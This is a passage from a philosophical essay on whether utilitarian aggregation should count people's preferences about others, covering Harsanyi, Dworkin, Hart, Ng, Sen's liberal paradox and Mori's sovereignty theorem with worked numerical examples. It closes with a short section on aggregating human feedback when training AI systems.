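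Benevolence can also disadvantage people who receive less of it. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people no harm and may even be pleased when they succeed, but who is more pleased when other white people do. Suppose a town has 1,000 white residents like him and a few black residents. Each white resident has a concern weight of 0.02 for every other white resident and 0.01 for every black one. Leaving aside the black residents' own concern for others, a white resident's welfare has a weight of about 21 in the total and a black resident's has a weight of 11. If a dose of medicine would do a black patient 15 units of good or a white patient 10, maximizing the total would mean giving it to the white patient, by 210 to 165. Harsanyi's rule would not change this result, because every concern weight in the town is positive.

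## Should all preferences about other people be left out?

An even-handed alternative to Harsanyi's rule sets every concern weight to zero, whether positive or negative. In the town with one dose of medicine, each patient's welfare then counts once, so the medicine goes to the black patient, by 15 to 10. The child with four loving relatives and the man with 100 enemies also count once each.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books that utilitarians should count only personal preferences and leave out external ones. In Dworkin's terms, a preference is personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about which goods or opportunities other people get.

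### Dworkin's argument from equal treatment

The essay compared two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas had turned Sweatt away because he was black, and the University of Washington had turned DeFunis away under a policy that favoured minority applicants. Dworkin thought one could condemn the Texas decision without condemning the Washington one, though many lawyers disagreed. He thought segregation could be defended only by adding up preferences, and that the total would include some that shouldn't be counted.

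Utilitarianism seems to treat people as equals, because a preference's influence depends only on how strong it is and how many people share it. Suppose a town can afford either a theatre, which 60 people would use, or a swimming pool, which 40 would use. If all of them care equally, the town should build the theatre. But suppose another 100 residents, who would use neither, mildly prefer the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. If each cares 0.3 times as much as a user, the pool wins by 70 to 60. The theatregoers lose because their neighbours look down on them, and the swimmers benefit from other people's approval as well as from their own preference, which Dworkin called "a form of double counting".

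Dworkin applied the same objection to arguments that look purely economic. Texas could have said that law firms had no use for black lawyers because hiring them would drive clients away. The lost business would be real, but Sweatt would still lose his place because of what other people thought of him. Some personal preferences also depend on external ones. A white student's wish for white classmates is a personal preference, but he may have it only because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin thought that where prejudice is widespread, nobody can work out what the total would be without it. He therefore defended constitutional rights as a practical substitute for filtering preferences. A right can forbid in advance the decisions that prejudice is likely to produce.

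In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin illustrated the argument with a woman called Sarah. Few people would accept a constitution that gave her preferences twice the weight of anyone else's. But one that counts all preferences equally can still give hers double weight if enough people love her, as four relatives' love did for the child.

Dworkin also argued that a utilitarian who counts some external preferences falls into contradiction. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less than other people's. Utilitarians have to regard this view as false and oppose it, so they can't also have a duty to help satisfy it. Chang replies that this isn't strictly a contradiction, because someone can reject a theory and try to talk people out of it while still counting the wishes of those who believe it. That seems right. But Chang adds that such a utilitarian becomes partly a political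 pollster, who makes some people worse off to carry out popular views that the utilitarian rejects. Dworkin's argument also excludes fewer preferences than he hoped, because people who are simply fond of Sarah aren't asserting a rival theory of justice. Chang therefore excludes their fondness on the more general ground that it isn't impartial.

### Hart's reply

Hart denied that counting external preferences counts anyone's preferences twice. If 50 people want Sarah to do well, the total includes each of their wishes once, along with her own wishes for herself. So he thought that leaving out the 50 people's wishes would undercount those people.

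Dworkin answered that this would be a good objection if preferences worked like votes. If someone uses their only vote to benefit Sarah, discarding it leaves them with no say. But someone who reports a preference about Sarah to a utilitarian keeps all their other preferences at full strength, so they lose nothing for themselves if the utilitarian ignores that one.

Whether this answer works depends on how we add up people's utilities. Under relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utility to the same range, people do have something like one vote to divide. In the earlier example, a relative who loved the child contributed 0.8 to her own weight and 0.2 to the child's. If we removed the 0.2 after rescaling, she would count for less than a selfish neighbour. To avoid Hart's objection, we would have to remove external preferences before rescaling.

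Hart also asked about the 1967 repeal of England's laws against homosexual relationships. He suggested that liberals' disinterested preferences had tipped the balance, and asked how counting them could have denied anyone equal treatment. Dworkin replied that the liberals had argued that the law was unjust, and hadn't offered their own numbers as a reason for repeal. He said their argument would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with it. In July 1976, answering readers' letters in The New York Review of Books, he had similarly argued that if fairness requires a welfare programme, the programme is no less justified in a society that dislikes it, though it is less likely to pass.

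Under Dworkin's rule, people can still care about others and vote with others' interests in mind. The rule treats their convictions as arguments for other people to assess, and gives a conviction no extra weight for being popular. This answers Hart's example, but it means utilitarians can no longer expect a total of preferences to settle questions of justice.

### Ascetics, recyclers and hens

Removing every preference that depends on a view about other people leads to odd results. Chang describes an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin wouldn't count this preference, so a government that followed his rule would have some reason to push the ascetic into consuming more. It would also have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because it would count their effort as a burden and ignore the satisfaction they get from acting on their convictions.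 Chang would instead count whatever people want for their own lives, for whatever reason, and exclude only what they want for other people's lives. The ascetic could then live simply but would get no help in making others do the same.

The even-handed rule also excludes people's willingness to pay to help hens, because that willingness reflects an external preference. Animals are then left out of the total unless we count their welfare directly.

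### Harsanyi in 1988, and Ng's distinction

Harsanyi eventually adopted Dworkin's rule. According to Chang, Harsanyi agreed in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. His earlier argument from goodwill doesn't justify this, because it supports keeping benevolent preferences. Excluding those as well requires a further premise about treating people equally, such as Dworkin's.

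Harsanyi still thought that altruism was real and rational. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he objects to equating utility with happiness, partly because parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. He defines utility by a person's informed preferences, which are much like the true preferences described earlier. If Anna would still care about Ben with full information, her utility under this definition includes that concern, so the double counting remains unless we remove the concern.

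The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), concludes that we should ultimately add up happiness instead. Ng distinguishes two ways in which Anna can care about Ben. The "minding effect" is the happiness she gets from seeing him do well or helping him. The "concerning effect" is her concern for his welfare beyond its effect on her own happiness. Ng would count only the minding effect. If we measure welfare by happiness, u_A in the formula U_A = u_A + c·u_B already includes the minding effect, and c·u_B is the concerning effect. So Ng's rule adds u_A and u_B.

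Suppose Ben recovers from an illness, which raises his welfare by 10. Anna has a concern weight of 0.5 for him, and the news also makes her 1 unit happier. The gain is 11 under Ng's rule and 16 if full utilities are added up. If Anna never hears the news, the gains are 10 and 15.

But if Anna's pleasure at Ben's recovery counts, a sadist's pleasure at Ben's pain seems to count as well. Suppose an enemy has a concern weight of −0.5 for Ben, and someone hurts Ben by 10 units. If the enemy never finds out, the loss is 10 under Ng's rule, but only 5 if we add up full utilities. If the enemy watches and gets 3 units of pleasure, the loss under Ng's rule falls to 7. With 20 such spectators, the result is a net gain of 50.

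Ng's rule therefore gives no weight to secret malice, but it rates cruelty as better when there is an audience. A government that followed the rule would do better to hire an actor, who could give the spectators the same pleasure without anyone being in pain. Smart could accept that, because he thought a pleasure was bad only if it harmed somebody. But if no actor can fool the crowd, whether the rule protects Ben depends on how many people are watching.

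We could exclude the minding effect too. Dworkin quotes a British committee on obscenity, which argued that if the law could stop people from doing something merely because the thought of it upset others, they would have no real liberty left. But excluding every feeling about other people would also exclude a mother's grief for her son, which is suffering as real as any other. If we want to count her grief but not the spectators' pleasure, we have to judge feelings by what they are about, and the rule is no longer even-handed.

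### Sen's liberal paradox

Letting people decide about their own lives can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Sen showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two potential readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

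| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen's condition of liberalism gives each person the final say over at least one pair of options. Combined with the Pareto principle, it leads to a circle:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He would rather not read it, so it is better that nobody does.
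2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He would like to read it, so that is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle that is better.
4. Prude reading it is therefore better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Every option is worse than some other.

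The circle depends on what each man wants the other to read. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and both would be satisfied. Dworkin's rule picks that outcome regardless of what they want each other to read, even though both men would rather Prude read the book instead of Lewd.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule, though he granted that it is hard to reject something every member of a community wants. Chang proposes keeping the principle by letting people give up their rights. Prude and Lewd may agree that only Prude will read the book, and if they can't agree, each decides for himself. External preferences then carry no weight when people disagree, but a unanimous preference is always followed.

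This handles the four relatives who want to pay for a child's education, since all five people are in favour. But it would also grant the two hostile groups their wish for everybody to lose a unit of welfare. (Chang assumes the Pareto principle for the sake of argument and doesn't defend it for every social choice.)

### Mori's sovereignty theorem

Mori keeps a much stronger form of liberalism and gives up the Pareto principle. His axiom, individual sovereignty, covers every choice that affects only one person's outcome. If two lotteries give everyone except Ben the same chances, including the same chances of winning or losing together, society must rank those lotteries as Ben does.

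Mori also assumes that society and each person maximise expected utility, and that everyone's preferences satisfy Fishburn's condition. Each person's utility function is therefore the sum of a self-regarding part s and an other-regarding part o. Under these assumptions, society respects sovereignty if and only if its own utility function has the form

W = w_A·s_A + w_B·s_B + …

with a positive weight for each person. The other-regarding parts have disappeared, and people's concern for one another can affect only the weights.

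With two people, the argument goes like this:

1. Take the coin tosses with shared and opposite fates. Ben has the same chances in both, so sovereignty requires society to rank them as Anna does.
2. Anna is indifferent, by Fishburn's condition, so society must be indifferent too.
3. Society maximises expected utility, so this indifference means that its utility function is a sum of one part about Anna's outcome and one about Ben's. (The algebra is the same as it was for Anna's own function.)
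4. Now hold Ben's outcome fixed. Society must rank lotteries over Anna's outcomes as she does, and only s_A affects her ranking. Two expected-utility functions that rank every lottery alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so society's part about Anna is s_A times a positive number, plus a constant that makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

The axiom covers only choices that affect one person, but the conclusion extends to choices that affect everybody. In the earlier example, 10,001 people enjoyed betting on horses but disapproved of one another's betting, so all of them preferred a ban. Sovereignty requires society to let each of them bet when the choice affects nobody else's outcome. The theorem implies that society must also reject the general ban, because it would lower everyone's self-regarding utility by one unit and the disapproval no longer counts. This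 is nearly the reverse of the Ethical Mirror, in which a society that obeys the Pareto principle largely ignores self-regarding preferences.

Mori points out that either side can use the theorem. People who want to exclude preferences about other people can appeal to sovereignty, while those who think a wealthy voter's concern for fairness should count can treat the theorem as an argument against such a strong form of liberalism.

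Sovereignty also settles less when people's outcomes are tied together. Two of Anna's three options for the garden, building the garage and clearing the land for nothing, leave Ben with the same outcome, so sovereignty lets Anna choose between them. Ben gets no similar choice, because no two options differ only in what happens to him. Mori extends the theorem to cases like this and finds that the strength of sovereignty depends on which combinations of outcomes are possible.

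### Weights that come from everyone's concern

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Mori suggests deriving them from people's concern for one another, because anyone who gives to one charity rather than another, or supports a policy with winners and losers, is already comparing benefits to different people. Let α_ij be the weight that person i puts on person j's self-regarding utility, including i's weight on themselves. Society's weight on j is then the geometric mean of everyone's weights on j:

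w_j = (α_1j × α_2j × … × α_nj)^(1/n)

An ordinary average of people's comparisons can give contradictory results. Suppose one person values a benefit to Ben four times as much as a benefit to Carla, another values it a quarter as much, and a third values the two equally. The average of 4, ¼ and 1 is 1.75, so society would favour Ben. But if we compare Carla with Ben instead, the ratios are ¼, 4 and 1, which also average 1.75, so society would favour Carla. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so it favours neither.

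Mori proves that with three or more people, only the geometric mean satisfies three conditions:

- Independence of outside concerns: if only some people's outcomes are at stake, society's ranking depends only on everyone's preferences about those people.
- Unanimity: if everybody has exactly the same preferences, society has them too.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which preferences.

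Independence of outside concerns means that society's ratio between Ben and Carla can depend only on individuals' ratios between those two. Society's ratio of Ben to Carla, multiplied by its ratio of Carla to a fourth person, must also equal its ratio of Ben to that person. Together, these requirements mean that society's ratio must be the product of individuals' ratios, each raised to some power. Anonymity makes the powers equal, and unanimity makes them add up to 1.

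The method has some attractive features. For example, if we divide a town into districts, combine the preferences within each district and then combine the results in proportion to population, the answer doesn't depend on where we draw the boundaries. But the method can reject a plan that everyone wants. The table applies weights from one of Mori's examples to a plan that would lower Anna's self-regarding utility by 17 and raise Ben's and Carla's by 16 each.

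| | Weight on Anna | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carla | Value of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | −17 + 16 + 16 = 15 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | ⅛ | −17 + 16 + 2 = 1 |
| Carla | 1 | ⅛ | 1 | −17 + 2 + 16 = 1 |
| Society | 1 | ½ | ½ | −17 + 8 + 8 = −1 |

All three people support the plan, including Anna, who pays for it. Society still opposes it because Ben and Carla care little about each other, which halves the weight each of them gets.

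Anonymity also means that Ben's concern for himself is only one of the numbers that determine his weight. In a large city, his weight therefore depends almost entirely on what other people think of him, which is what Dworkin wanted to prevent. Society's weights can thus inherit people's prejudices, a worry Mori raises himself. In the town with one dose of medicine, nearly every white resident values other white residents twice as much as black ones, so society's weights are also in a ratio of about two to one. The white patient gets the medicine by about 20 to 15, as under Harsanyi's rule. Sovereignty doesn't require this result, since the theorem also allows equal weights.

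The method doesn't cover malice, because Mori assumes that everyone gives everyone else a positive weight. If one resident were indifferent to Ben, the product would be zero and Ben's welfare would get no weight. The formula also fails with negative weights, because two enemies with weights of −0.5 would contribute −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 to the product, the same as two friends with weights of 0.5. Mori's assumption also excludes paternalism, because it requires each person's concern for Ben to follow Ben's own self-regarding preferences, including his attitude to risk.

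### The case for counting what people actually want

Economists who ignore people's views about fairness still have to rank policies, and may end up relying on their own values. Manski argues that in a democracy, a social welfare function should instead express the population's values, including its varied preferences about equity. Fehr and Charness argue that because economics is committed to respecting people's preferences, it shouldn't ignore their preferences about inequality or equal opportunity.

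Manski shows that economists can't ignore preferences about other people just because people so often act as if they had none. Suppose each person's utility has one part about their own situation and a separate part about how society distributes opportunities. In a very large population, one person's choices have practically no effect on the distribution, so everyone behaves as if they cared only about themselves. But if one of them could choose a policy for the whole society, they might well accept a lower income in return for more equality.

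Economists usually set aside altruism and jealousy. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that they do this so that what people get won't depend on who happens to attract benevolence or malevolence. Manski treats this as a way of simplifying the analysis, but it is also a moral reason, much the same one Dworkin gave. Manski's proposal doesn't really address it. His general framework also allows preferences for discrimination against certain groups, though he concentrates on preferences for equity.

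Dworkin could support most of the policies that fair-minded voters want, because he can defend them as fair. The disagreement matters most when a majority is wrong. Suppose 90% of a town want its few black residents to have worse schools. If we add up everyone's preferences, this may count strongly in favour of worse schools, while Dworkin would give it no weight. His approach protects minorities better, but someone still has to decide which convictions about justice are correct. In a democracy the same voters often decide this, which is why Dworkin relied so heavily on constitutional rights.

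### Welfare and judgement in AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback face a version of this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the usual techniques combine many people's stated preferences, even though the result may not track those people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They add that these techniques treat a judgement about one norm as if it were an all-things-considered preference. Suppose three people choose between two plans for Ben's garden. One picks a plan because it would suit her best, another because he thinks it is fairer, and a third because it would annoy Ben. A system that records only their choices would treat all three as the same kind of preference.

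If the system's task is to compare total welfare, it needs to know how each plan would affect each person's own life. It shouldn't count the judgement that one plan is fairer as another benefit, because that judgement already takes everyone's interests into account and adding it would count them again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. Ben's neighbours might agree, for example, that a planning assistant should consider how a plan affects each of them but shouldn't help any of them to spite another. Even a neighbour who disliked Ben would have some reason to accept that standard, since it would also protect her from anyone who wanted to spite her.
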